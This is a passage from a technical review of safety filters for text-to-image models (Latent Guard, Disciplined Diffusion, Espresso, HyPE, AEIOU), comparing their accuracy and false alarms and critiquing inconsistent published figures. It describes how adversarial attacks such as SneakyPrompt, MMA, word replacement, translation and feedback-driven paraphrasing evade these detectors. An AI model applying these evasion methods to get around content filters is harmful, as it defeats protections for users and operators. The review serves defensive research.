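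Latent Guard's accuracy of 0.868 on explicit prompts is low for an AUROC of 0.985. The researchers used one threshold for all versions of CoPro, and a threshold loose enough to catch disguised prompts also catches more safe ones. If it caught nearly all the explicit unsafe prompts, as the AUROC suggests, it must have blocked roughly a quarter of the safe ones, which would be far too many for a public service.

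### The list still matters

A learned comparison can recognise a concept in unfamiliar wording, but only if that concept, or something close to it, is on the detector's list. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting random parts of the list without retraining the detector. The table gives the resulting accuracy. Unsafe Diffusion is a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and the last column combines I2P with harmless COCO captions.

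| Share of list kept | CoPro, known, explicit | CoPro, new, explicit | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P and COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.701 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.600 | 0.629 |
| 25% | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.560 | 0.596 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.561 |

On known concepts, the detector reaches an accuracy of 0.810 even with a tenth of the concept list. It seems to place many unsafe captions near several related concepts, so a caption can still match one of them when its own concept is missing from the list. This works less well for new concepts, although a tenth of that list is only about 15 concepts, compared with about 58 for the known ones. Removing half the list lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points on Unsafe Diffusion, but by only 7 on the I2P mixture.

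Latent Guard's dependence on a list has a benefit, because learning to find a named concept apparently carries over to unfamiliar prompts better than learning a general boundary between safe and unsafe. An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier trained with the same architecture and data had an accuracy of 0.737 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.654 on the I2P mixture, lower than Latent Guard's with the full list.

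*CGCE* (2025) gives up some of this flexibility. It also trains on pairs of prompts written by a language model, one with the target concept and one without, and uses attention to emphasise the tokens related to that concept. But it then uses a small trained classifier instead of a distance threshold to make the decision. A new concept would presumably need new pairs and more training.

Some harmful requests involve no forbidden concept. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) collects pairs of concepts that are each acceptable alone but produce an unsafe image when a prompt combines them in a certain way. Hate speech and discrimination account for 14 of the pairs, and violence for 12. Adding either concept to the forbidden list would also block its harmless uses. An operator could list a phrase that describes the combination, but would have to anticipate the combination first.

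### Retests on other prompts

Liu and colleagues already had weaker results outside CoPro, with an AUROC of 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on the mixture of I2P and COCO captions. They tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, so the accuracy of 0.701 on the I2P mixture may be higher than a single fixed threshold would give.

They also measured the share of images that were unsafe when the filter replaced the output of blocked prompts with a blank picture. That share fell from 36.5% to 6.6% on I2P and from 47.1% to 2.9% on Unsafe Diffusion. These reductions don't show how often the filter blocks safe prompts, since a filter that blocked every prompt would reduce both figures to zero.

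Two later studies included Latent Guard among the detectors they compared with their own. Wang and colleagues tested it on COCO captions and a broad collection of harmful prompts, where its AUROC was 0.758. It caught 50% of the harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 14%. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 17%. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, used several sets of matched harmful and harmless prompts. The two studies overlap enough for a rough comparison of the share of prompts that Latent Guard flagged:

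| Prompts | Wang and colleagues | Maljkovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless COCO captions | 14% | 16% |
| Plain harmful prompts from the SneakyPrompt researchers | 36% | 41% |
| Adversarial prompts made with SneakyPrompt | 24% | 18% |
| Adversarial prompts made with MMA | 78% | 80% |
| I2P | 25% of milder, 36% of more harmful | 35% of a selected subset |

The prompts in each row are not identical. For example, Maljkovic and colleagues applied SneakyPrompt to ViSU, a different set of captions, and optimised their MMA strings against a different text encoder from the one Latent Guard uses. Both teams had an interest in showing that their own detector was better. Even so, the figures are similar, so a mistake by one team is unlikely to explain the poor results.

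The false alarms are as serious as the misses. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a filter with the error rates Wang and colleagues measured would stop about 50 of the harmful ones and nearly 1,400 harmless ones. And their COCO captions included very few hard benign prompts.

On ViSU, which pairs 5,000 harmful prompts with harmless versions, Latent Guard caught 52% of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, was 0.79, which implies a false positive rate of about 14%. After SneakyPrompt altered the harmful prompts, Latent Guard caught only 18% of them, with a precision of 0.49, so it flagged harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones. When Maljkovic and colleagues machine-translated the original ViSU prompts, Latent Guard caught 50% of the harmful ones in Italian, 38% in Spanish and 25% in French.

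They also ran a program that paraphrased prompts using each detector's answers as feedback. The program succeeded against Latent Guard on 95% of the I2P subset. About 65% of those prompts had passed without paraphrasing.

### Why the results differ

The choice of threshold can explain some of the low detection rates, but not the low AUROC. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and detection rate, on 2,000 training prompts. A looser threshold would have caught more than half of the harmful prompts, but with a false alarm rate above 14%. The AUROC was low because Latent Guard ranked their prompts less accurately than those in CoPro, and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

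Latent Guard often fails on undisguised prompts that differ from its training data, so adversarial disguise does not explain most of the gap either. It missed about 60% of the harmful prompts from SneakyPrompt before any search program had changed them. In Maljkovic and colleagues' test, it caught 81% of the plain prompts in the MMA dataset and 80% of the adversarial ones, so the inserted strings barely affected detection. Replacing words had a larger effect, reducing detection from 52% to 18% on ViSU.

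CoPro's test captions closely resemble that training data because the same language model wrote both from the same instructions. When Liu and colleagues tested SneakyPrompt, they let it replace only the concept within a CoPro caption, and Latent Guard reached an AUROC of 0.887. The rest of the caption still resembled the training examples, and so did the safe captions in the comparison. The 0.887 therefore mostly shows that the detector can handle an unfamiliar string in a familiar sentence. The later teams also reported results for SneakyPrompt, but they used complete prompts from other sources.

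The safe twins may be a particular weakness. They are all meant to be very positive, so a detector could partly learn to separate cheerful sentences from grim ones. COCO captions, such as one about a bus at a kerb, are neutral in tone, which could help explain why Latent Guard flags about one in seven of them. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) builds its pairs in the opposite direction, starting with a real, safe picture and caption and generating a harmful counterpart that expresses one or more of CoPro's concepts. The safe half then has the tone of real captions, though the harmful half is still synthetic.

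Automatically written data can also be mislabeled. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports irrelevant and safe prompts in the unsafe class of CoProV2, a successor to CoPro. If CoPro has similar errors, the detector would learn to treat some harmless captions as matches.

The concept list is another likely cause. A list that suits CoPro but covers another test set poorly could lower accuracy there, much as deleting entries did. I2P, which supplied nearly half of the harmful prompts in Wang and colleagues' collection, is especially difficult for any list. While building T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues found that only 32% of the images generated from I2P prompts were risky. They attribute risky images from such datasets mainly to ambiguous wording and randomness in generation, so the prompts may contain no concept for a detector to find.

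A prompt can be labelled by what it requests or by the image it produces. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, labelled each prompt according to an image generated from it. Only 21% of the images from CoPro prompts were unsafe. With these labels, they report that Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.744 on CoPro and 0.616 on I2P. By this standard, blocking a harmful request that produced a harmless image is an error. A detector given only the prompt cannot avoid such errors, because the image also depends on the seed.

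Liu, Zhang and Long report values between 0.35 and 0.38 for Latent Guard on adversarial prompts from MMA, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell. The harmless class in those tests included attacks that had failed to produce an unsafe image, so the figures do not simply measure how well Latent Guard separates attacks from ordinary requests.

Their figures for Latent Guard may also be too low because of how they calculated AUROC. On CoPro, I2P and their own dataset, its AUROC equals its recall to four decimal places. Calculating AUROC from final allow-or-block decisions instead of the underlying scores, and averaging recall over the safe and unsafe classes, would produce this match. If this is the explanation, the 0.744 describes performance at one threshold, and the fairer comparison is with Latent Guard's original accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, not its AUROC of 0.91 to 0.985. That would leave a much smaller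 gap.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to retrain Latent Guard on new pairs without changing the list, then change the list without retraining. Liu and colleagues recommend that operators generate their own pairs and adapt them to the prompts they receive. Private training data would also make the detector harder to attack, because anyone can download the published weights and test prompts against them. Liu and colleagues also suggest running an ordinary word list before Latent Guard and an image filter after generation.

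## Does comparing a prompt with whole groups of prompts expose it?

Latent Guard compares prompts with concepts better than plain CLIP does, but it still blocks a prompt if a single concept is close enough, and it ignores any resemblance to harmless prompts. Disciplined Diffusion, a system that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, compares each prompt with both harmful and benign examples. They argue that an attacker can push one similarity score under a threshold, but the resulting prompt will still be near harmful examples and is "unlikely to resemble the collective distribution of benign samples".

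This hypothesis combines two claims: adversarial prompts stay close to harmful ones, and they stay far from benign ones. Either could be true without the other. One would expect different kinds of prompts to fall roughly as follows:

| | Close to benign examples | Far from benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to harmful examples** | Hard benign prompts, fluent rewording | Plain harmful prompts |
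| **Far from harmful examples** | Ordinary requests | Garbled strings, unfamiliar languages |

Plain harmful prompts and ordinary requests are easy to classify because both comparisons give the same result. The two cells where the comparisons disagree each contain both harmful and harmless prompts, so a detector has to rely on smaller differences.

Liu and colleagues' tests of CLIPScore cast some doubt on the claim about harmful examples, because prompts altered by the attack P4D were usually further from every listed concept than harmless captions were. Complete prompts may work better as examples than concept names, since a disguised request can resemble other disguised requests without resembling the name of the concept it disguises.

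### How the comparison works

Disciplined Diffusion starts with CLIP's summary embedding of the prompt, h, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. A small neural network g turns h into a new embedding, z = g(h). Zhang and colleagues train g on prompts labelled malicious or benign. For each prompt in a batch, training raises the similarity to the closest prompt with the same label and lowers the similarity to prompts with the other label. The loss for prompt i has roughly this form:

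$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{e^{a_i/T} + \sum_{k:\,y_k \ne y_i} e^{\cos(z_i, z_k)/T}}$$

Here a_i is the similarity to the closest prompt with the same label, y is the label, and T controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate. Because only the closest match with the same label counts, training doesn't force a violent prompt towards a sexual one, so harmful prompts can form several separate clusters.

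The system also keeps a bank of example prompts, stored as embeddings with a category such as "benign", "violence" or "sexual content". For a new prompt, it retrieves the K most similar harmful examples and the K most similar benign ones, with K normally set to 11. It combines the similarities within each group into one number, m for the harmful group and b for the benign group. Zhang and colleagues call these numbers distances but calculate them from cosine similarities, so a higher value means closer. A second small network, q, which they train on the same labelled prompts, turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

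$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q(m,b)}}$$

According to their definition, a higher s means that the prompt is more likely to be benign.

The method Zhang and colleagues propose measures a prompt's closeness to only 11 benign examples, so an attacker's prompt can evade it while being unlike all the other benign ones. The attacker therefore doesn't need to imitate an entire benign distribution, which they argue is hard to do.

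An operator can add examples to the bank without retraining either network, much like adding a word to a concept list. The search takes little time compared with generating an image. A classifier that takes the embedding directly, such as the one Qi and colleagues train on the end-of-sequence token, gets more information than m and b provide. Zhang and colleagues compare their system mainly with methods that alter the generator or check the image, not with such a classifier, so it is unclear whether the bank improves detection.

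For a flagged prompt, Disciplined Diffusion generates the picture, adds noise to one small patch of the latent at a time, and measures how much each change reduces the picture's similarity to the retrieved harmful examples. It then blurs the patches that reduced the similarity most and returns the result.

### The three prompts again

In the earlier example, the harmless figure-drawing prompt was more similar to a forbidden concept (0.31) than the reworded harmful prompt was (0.28), so any threshold that blocked the harmful prompt would also block the harmless one. Now suppose the filter compares the same prompts with groups of prompts. The numbers for this comparison are also invented, and for simplicity q(m, b) = 10(b − m).

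| Prompt | Highest similarity to one concept | Harmful group, m | Benign group, b | Score, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Reworded harmful | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Figure drawing | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

If the filter flags every prompt with a score below 0.5, it classifies all three correctly. The reworded prompt resembles other veiled requests for sexual images, while the figure-drawing prompt resembles prompts about art classes and charcoal sketches.

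Comparing with the harmful group alone would have been enough here, with any threshold between 0.40 and 0.52. The benign group becomes necessary if the figure-drawing prompt is also close to harmful examples, which is plausible because it mentions a nude model. If that prompt had m = 0.55 and b = 0.62, it would look more harmful than the reworded prompt by m alone, but its score of 0.67 would still count as safe. However, an attacker who rewrote the harmful request to sound like an art class could reach similar values of m and b.

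Zhang and colleagues did not run an experiment without the benign half of the bank, so they did not measure how much that half contributes. They therefore did not separately test their claim that adversarial prompts stand out by their distance from benign ones.

### High flag rates, unknown false alarms

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on four sets of harmful prompts: 931 nudity-related prompts from I2P, the two versions of SneakyPrompt, and NSFW-56k, a set of 56,000 captions that a program wrote for explicit images. They varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

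| Test set | Flagged at 0.05 | Flagged at 0.25 | Bypass at 0.05 | Bypass at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, nudity | 98% | 91% | 14% | 18% |
| SneakyPrompt, natural words | 99% | 98% | 18% | 19% |
| SneakyPrompt, invented words | 99% | 98% | 20% | 24% |
| NSFW-56k | 94% | 91% | 17% | 20% |

The bypass rate is the share of prompts whose final picture the Stable Diffusion safety checker still classifies as harmful. It mostly reflects the blurring rather than the detection. For invented words at a threshold of 0.05, the bypass rate was 20%, but the detector missed only 1% of prompts, so at least 19 of those percentage points came from prompts it had flagged. The checker's errors can also raise or lower the rate.

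Only the SneakyPrompt sets consist of prompts that a program optimised to evade a filter, and it optimised them against a different filter from this detector. All four sets concern sexual content, so they don't test the bank's violence category. Zhang and colleagues don't say where their training prompts or the bank's examples came from. If they came from the same collections as the test prompts, high flag rates would be much less surprising.

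The most important gap is that Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their system flags benign prompts. A detector that flagged every prompt would reach 100% on all four sets. They list false positive rates of up to 99% as a problem with existing filters, but for their own system they report only the quality of images generated from COCO captions. The average CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, was 24.45, compared with 24.56 for unprotected Stable Diffusion. A perceptual measure of image quality was 0.78 for both.

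These averages can hide many false alarms, because blurring part of a picture may barely change its score. Another of their experiments, which applied the blurring step to every COCO caption, allows a rough estimate. It lowered the CLIP score by 0.96, to 23.60, while the complete system lowered it by 0.11. If the loss is proportional to the number of captions flagged, the system would have flagged about 11% of them. But their text gives the score for blurring every caption as 24.4, which would raise the estimate to about 69%. The published figures therefore don't establish even roughly how often the detector flags harmless prompts.

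Li and colleagues chose their detector's safety threshold using 200 benign prompts and measured false alarms on a separate set. *InGuard* defines a "benign disturbance" rate, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or changes in meaning. This rate would suit Disciplined Diffusion well, because that system's false alarms result in altered pictures instead of refusals.

It is also unclear how the threshold works. The stated rule flags a prompt if s is below the threshold, so a higher threshold should flag at least as many prompts. In the results, however, a higher threshold usually flags fewer. Zhang and colleagues also write that lower thresholds flag more prompts, and they give an example of a harmless prompt, about a man licking a woman's hair, that scores below the threshold and passes unchanged.

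This would all make sense if s measured harm and the system flagged prompts above the threshold. But then the default threshold of 0.05 would flag anything with more than an estimated 5% chance of being harmful, which could cause very many false alarms. Under the rule as written, the same default would flag only prompts with an estimated 95% chance of being harmful, and the reworded prompt that scored 0.11 in the example above would pass. Neither version fully explains the results on NSFW-56k, where the flag rate is 92% at a threshold of 0.10, 93% at 0.15 and 92% again at 0.20. The rate could vary this way if each threshold was tested on a different sample of prompts.

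### Removal rates that don't fit together

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much nudity the system removed. An automatic detector counted exposed body parts in the pictures, and the removal rate is the percentage reduction from unprotected Stable Diffusion. In the main comparison, the system had a removal rate of 99.5% on SneakyPrompt's natural-word version. SafeGen, a defence that changes the generator without examining the prompt, reached 98.2%, so a high removal rate doesn't by itself show that a system can recognise adversarial prompts.

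A second experiment tested the system with individual components removed:

| Version | Nudity removed |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 92.8% |
| Raw CLIP embeddings instead of z | 83.2% |
| Detection, with flagged prompts blocked | 74.5% |
| Blurring for every prompt, without detection | 65.2% |

The complete system removed 92.8% of the nudity here, compared with 99.5% in the main comparison. The paper uses the label "S-N" for natural words in one table and for nonsense words in another, but a mix-up can't explain the difference, because the main comparison reports 98.4% for nonsense words. Zhang and colleagues say they used the same sampling protocol here as in their tests of combined defences, where the system again removed 99.5%.

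The result for blocking is harder to explain, because 25.5% of the nudity remained. If the detector flagged 99% of the prompts, the missed 1% would have had to produce about 34 times as much nudity per prompt as the others. More likely, the detector flagged far fewer prompts in this experiment than in the threshold tests. The CLIP scores also suggest this. Blocking nearly every picture should greatly reduce how well the pictures match the harmful prompts, but the score was 21.38, compared with 21.77 for unprotected Stable Diffusion.

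The complete system removed 92.8% of nudity, while the version that blocks flagged prompts removed 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to prompts that evade the detector, but those prompts would evade it in the complete system too. For every flagged prompt, the complete system blurs part of a picture that the blocking version would have withheld altogether, so it should remove no more nudity than blocking does. It also shouldn't do much better than blurring the pictures for every prompt, which removed only 65.2%, because it blurs pictures only for flagged prompts.

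Zhang and colleagues' example pictures don't match the described method either. They write that the system doesn't produce blurred pictures, and they describe a picture in which two partly nude figures became fully clothed, which Gaussian blurring can't do. The system that produced the results may have differed from the one described, in which case the ablation is weak evidence of why it worked.

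With that caution, the drop from 92.8% to 83.2% when the system uses raw CLIP embeddings suggests that the additional training helps. The experiment can't show whether it helps detection or blurring, because the system uses the same embeddings to find prompts and to choose which parts of a picture to change.

The best number of neighbours, K, is similarly uncertain. Performance peaked near K = 11. For one explicit prompt, the 11 closest harmful examples had similarities from 0.59 down to about 0.2. With 20 or more, the system retrieved examples with similarities as low as 0.07, which had little to do with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues relate this number to the dimensionality of the region of sexual content in the embedding space, but don't show how they estimated that dimensionality. They also don't give the size of the bank. A larger bank would probably contain more close examples, so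 the best K could change whenever an operator adds new ones.

Maljkovic and colleagues found stronger evidence that neighbouring prompts carry useful information. They examined the five nearest neighbours of each of 23,172 safe and unsafe prompts, mostly matched pairs from ViSU. With ordinary CLIP embeddings, 78% of the neighbours had the same label as the prompt, compared with about 50% expected from random labels. This is encouraging because matched pairs are a fairly hard test.

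However, the two classes did not form clearly separate clusters. CLIP's silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when groups overlap, was only 0.017. Harmful and benign prompts therefore seem to occupy many small, interleaved regions, which favours comparing a prompt with its nearest examples over drawing one simple boundary around each class. But the harmful prompts were mainly plain rather than adversarial, so the result supports group comparison in general more than the claim about adversarial prompts.

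### One forbidden and one acceptable concept

A filter can check for resemblance to harmless content without a bank of examples. In *Espresso*, Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) compare each generated image with an unacceptable concept and an acceptable counterpart, such as "violence" and "peaceful". They argue that an attacker can evade a filter that checks only the unacceptable concept by moving the image away from that concept in any direction. To evade Espresso, the attacker also has to bring the image closer to the acceptable concept than to the unacceptable one.

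With v as the image embedding and c_u and c_a as the embeddings of the unacceptable and acceptable concepts, Espresso computes

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) = \frac{e^{100\cos(v,c_u)}}{e^{100\cos(v,c_u)} + e^{100\cos(v,c_a)}}$$

and blocks the image if this is above one half, which simply means that the unacceptable concept is closer. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.22 to "violence" and 0.20 to "peaceful". The difference of 0.02 gives a probability of about 88%. If both similarities fell by 0.05, the result would be the same, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.20 would now let the image through. This makes hand-tuned thresholds like those in the Stable Diffusion checker less necessary.

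The operator has to choose suitable pairs instead. For nudity, Das and colleagues chose "clean" as the counterpart after rejecting "clothed", which made the filter block acceptable pictures that showed a little skin. For the robot R2D2 the counterpart was "robot", and for named celebrities it was "man" or "woman". Some names caused trouble because they have several meanings. Nemo, for example, is both a cartoon fish and Jules Verne's submarine captain. A score for how well harmless images survived the filter was 0.37 out of 1 when the unacceptable concept was "Nemo" and 0.97 when it was "Nemo fish", although Das and colleagues measured the second figure on their validation set.

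They then fine-tuned CLIP to push each pair further apart, using ten acceptable and ten unacceptable prompts and one image for each. On adversarial images for nudity, the gap between the two similarities grew from 10.3 to 16.8 on their scale. For Elon Musk, it barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.71.

Das and colleagues compared Espresso with a classifier that other researchers had trained on 776 labelled images. Each cell gives the classifier's error rate first and Espresso's second:

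| Concept pair | Missed, I2P | Missed, SneakyPrompt | Wrongly blocked, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity / clean | 39% / 14% | 67% / 40% | 1% / 1% |
| Violence / peaceful | 90% / 20% | 71% / 14% | 1% / 8% |
| Disturbing / pleasing | 89% / 53% | 82% / 70% | 1% / 1% |
| Hateful / loving | 100% / 42% | 48% / 15% | 1% / 6% |

Espresso missed fewer images for every concept, but it wrongly blocked more harmless ones for violence and hateful content. An operator who ran all four checks could block up to 16% of ordinary COCO images if the errors fell on different images. Some of the "misses" on I2P may be correct decisions, because Das and colleagues appear to count all images from these prompts as unacceptable, even though many I2P prompts produce harmless pictures. A filter that flags too many images would therefore score better than it should.

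Espresso also held up fairly well when Das and colleagues modified attacks to account for the acceptable concept. Against the strongest of these, which had access to the internal parameters, it missed no images for nudity and 2% for disturbing and hateful content, but 38% for violence. Das and colleagues also proved that changes of less than 0.15 to an image embedding can't alter Espresso's decision. This guarantee covers only small changes, since the embeddings had an average length of 17, but they consider the bound loose and expect Espresso to be more robust in practice.

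This is good evidence that a system with two concepts can outperform a trained classifier, but it doesn't show how much the second concept helps, because Das and colleagues didn't remove the acceptable concept while keeping everything else the same. One word also represents harmless content poorly. A picture of a bus is neither violent nor especially peaceful, so a tiny difference in similarity may decide whether the filter blocks it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable images near the boundary can trigger false alarms, and leave testing them to future work.

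### A boundary around benign prompts

A one-class detector relies entirely on harmful prompts being different from benign ones. It learns the region that benign prompts occupy and treats everything outside it as suspicious. In principle, it can therefore detect new kinds of attack without developers having to supply examples of each. Its weakness is that harmless prompts can also fall outside that region, so it may flag them too.

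HyPE, which Maljkovic and colleagues published in April 2026, is a one-class detector in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows faster with distance from the centre than it does in flat space. A circle with a radius of 5 has a circumference of about 31 on a flat plane, but about 466 on a hyperbolic plane with a curvature of −1. This suits branching hierarchies, because a general idea can lie near the centre and its many specific versions can spread out further away.

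HyPE takes its text encoder from *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025), which treats unsafe content as a specific version of safe content. A caption about a bathroom belongs near the centre of the hyperbolic space, and a bloody version of the same scene belongs further out. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ViSU's 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption and picture and an unsafe caption and picture. Training places safe captions closest to the centre, followed by safe pictures, unsafe captions and unsafe pictures.

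Each prompt p becomes a point with coordinates (x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), and the centre is c₀ = (1/√κ, 0, …, 0), where −κ is the curvature. HyPE flags the prompt if its distance from the centre exceeds a radius R:

$$d(p, c_0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\,\operatorname{arccosh}\bigl(\sqrt{\kappa}\,x_0\bigr) > R$$

The encoder first produces an ordinary vector, then maps it into hyperbolic space so that the distance HyPE tests equals the vector's length. HyPE's rule is therefore a threshold on vector length, and two prompts about different subjects receive the same score if their vectors are equally long. Cosine similarity, by contrast, ignores length. The hyperbolic geometry affects the encoder's training, which arranges safe and unsafe captions by vector length, but it adds nothing to the final comparison.

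R is the only number that HyPE itself learns. With d_i as the distance of benign training prompt i, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,d_i - R)$$

The first term penalises a large radius, and the second penalises benign prompts that fall outside it. When their sum is minimised, the share of training prompts outside the radius is ν times R, so a larger ν leads to more false alarms. Maljkovic and colleagues set ν to 0.0325 because it gave the best balance of errors on a validation set of harmful and benign prompts.

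The next table shows HyPE's performance. The false alarm rates were calculated from the reported precision and detection rates, assuming each set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Test set | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 98% | 2% |
| Plain prompts from the MMA researchers | 92% | 2% |
| Plain prompts from the SneakyPrompt researchers | 93% | 44% |
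| Adversarial prompts made with MMA | 93% | 2% |
| Adversarial prompts made with SneakyPrompt from ViSU | 67% | 2% |
| ViSU in Spanish | 90% | 33% |
| ViSU in French | 87% | 29% |
| ViSU in Italian | 84% | 24% |

HyPE also caught 99% of NSFW-56k and 66% of a harmful subset of I2P, and flagged 1% of COCO captions. It did much better than Latent Guard on most of the same sets. For example, Latent Guard caught 18% of the adversarial ViSU prompts.

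Symbol injection hardly affected HyPE, even though Maljkovic and colleagues ran MMA directly against its text encoder. MMA is designed to reproduce the embedding of a harmful prompt, so a successful attack lands in the region that HyPE flags. Replacing words worked better, reducing detection on ViSU from 98% to 67%. Maljkovic and colleagues don't report how many of the missed prompts still produced the forbidden content, so some may no longer have been harmful. Neither attack was designed to get prompts inside HyPE's boundary, and one that was designed to do so was much more successful.

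The 44% false alarm rate comes from a small set of 182 pairs, but it shows how HyPE can fail on hard benign prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless half by altering harmful prompts, keeping much of their wording. One of the harmless prompts describes a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man. HyPE apparently places many such prompts beyond its boundary.

Translation causes a different kind of false alarm. HyPE flagged between 24% and 33% of harmless prompts translated into Spanish, French and Italian, compared with 2% of the English originals, because it had learned its boundary from English captions. Setting a separate radius for each language might reduce these errors, and Maljkovic and colleagues suggest training on the new language as a further step.

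HyPE's good results also don't show that harmful prompts are natural outliers. Maljkovic and colleagues trained R only on benign prompts, but the encoder had already learned from many pairs of safe and unsafe examples to put the unsafe ones further out. Those pairs came from ViSU, the dataset on which HyPE also got its best test results. Poppi and colleagues had already used a similar distance threshold to classify images. On a mixed collection from other sources, it missed 6.8% of the unsafe images but flagged 16.5% of the safe ones, the highest false alarm rate of the six classifiers they compared.

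To see whether the special encoder was necessary, Maljkovic and colleagues fitted a one-class boundary around ordinary CLIP embeddings of ViSU's benign prompts. They report a precision of 0.08, a detection rate of 0.96 and an F1 score of 0.66, but these numbers can't all be correct. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, precision can't fall below 0.49 at that detection rate, even if the detector flags every harmless prompt. A precision of about 0.50 would match the F1 score and would mean that the CLIP version flagged about 95% of the harmless prompts.

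That would be strange, because a boundary fitted to benign prompts from the same dataset should leave most similar prompts inside. The radius was probably far too small, so the experiment may understate what CLIP can do. A fairer test would tune both detectors to the same false positive rate on benign prompts, then compare how many harmful prompts each catches.

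## Where inside the generator do adversarial prompts look different?

Set-level comparison and HyPE both classify a prompt by its finished embedding, but a detector can use any of the values a text-to-image model computes between prompt and picture. Some detectors use the outputs of individual parts of the text encoder before CLIP merges them, some use the finished embedding, and others use the first steps of image generation. Their developers all report good results, but they disagree about whether the finished embedding separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and about whether adversarial wording hides a prompt from detectors that use that embedding.

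### Individual attention heads

The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head collects information from the prompt's tokens in its own way, and each layer adds up the outputs of its heads before passing the result on. AEIOU, the detector that Wang and colleagues built, reads these outputs before CLIP adds them up. For the end-of-sequence token, head h in layer l contributes

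$$c^{l,h} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here z_i is the representation of token i from the layer below, α_i is the weight the head gives this token, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head.

Wang and colleagues mapped the final CLIP embeddings of more than 35,000 prompts in two dimensions, and the benign and harmful ones overlapped considerably. When they mapped individual attention heads, some also showed overlap, but others had a distinct boundary between benign and harmful prompts. One head separated violent and hateful prompts from benign ones but not sexual prompts, while another separated sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones. The researchers conclude that CLIP encodes harmful content but mixes it with the rest of the prompt's meaning when it combines the heads. Two captions about a woman on a beach, only one of which describes her as naked, can therefore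 have similar final embeddings.

For each head, AEIOU finds the direction that best separates the two groups of training prompts. With μ_m and μ_b as the average outputs for harmful and benign prompts, and S_w as a measure of the spread within each group, the direction is

$$u = S_w^{-1}(\mu_m - \mu_b)$$

This method is called linear discriminant analysis. A simpler choice would be the direction from the benign average to the harmful one. Multiplying that direction by the inverse of S_w turns it away from dimensions in which prompts of the same kind vary a lot.

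Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, with a benign average of (1, 2) and a harmful average of (3, 3). Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages differ more in the first number, but the second separates the groups more reliably, so the formula gives the direction (0.5, 4), which relies mostly on the second. The groups are 1.24 standard deviations apart along the straight line between the averages and 2.24 apart along the new direction. If the scores follow bell curves, this raises the AUROC from about 0.81 to 0.94.

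AEIOU then projects a new prompt's output onto each head's direction and averages the results over all L layers and H heads per layer:

$$s(p) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \frac{\langle c_p^{l,h},\, u^{l,h}\rangle}{\lVert u^{l,h}\rVert}$$

In the example, a prompt with the output (2, 3.2) gets 3.42 from this head, close to the harmful average of 3.35 and well above the benign average of 2.11. Heads that can't separate the groups add noise to the score, but much of it should cancel out over 144 heads. Apart from the directions, AEIOU learns only a threshold.

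The published definition of S_w is probably a mistake. Linear discriminant analysis needs a matrix here, but the definition adds up squared lengths, which gives a single number. Dividing by that number would not change the direction of the line between the averages.

Wang and colleagues trained AEIOU on 2,000 prompts and tested it on the rest of their collection. They also tried two other text encoders, a larger CLIP model and T5.

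| Version of AEIOU | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.999 | 98.4% |
| Standard CLIP, no adversarial prompts in training | 0.998 | 98.2% |
| Larger CLIP | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| T5 | 0.998 | 97.0% |

The most informative version of AEIOU, trained without any adversarial prompts, flagged 99.1% of the MMA prompts, 98.1% of the SneakyPrompt ones and every prompt from Ring-A-Bell. Training on attacks raised the SneakyPrompt figure to 99.0%, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of 103 prompts, which would make the difference a single prompt. Along AEIOU's directions, nearly all the adversarial prompts therefore fall on the same side as plain harmful ones. This supports the idea that an altered prompt stays recognisably harmful somewhere in the encoder. However, the training data did include indirect wording, because Wang and colleagues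 count I2P as plain harmful.

A detector trained on only ten prompts, five benign and five harmful, reached an AUROC of 0.988 and caught 85% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. This is suspiciously good, because five harmful prompts can't cover sex, violence, hate and self-harm. The directions may partly capture how COCO captions differ from every other collection.

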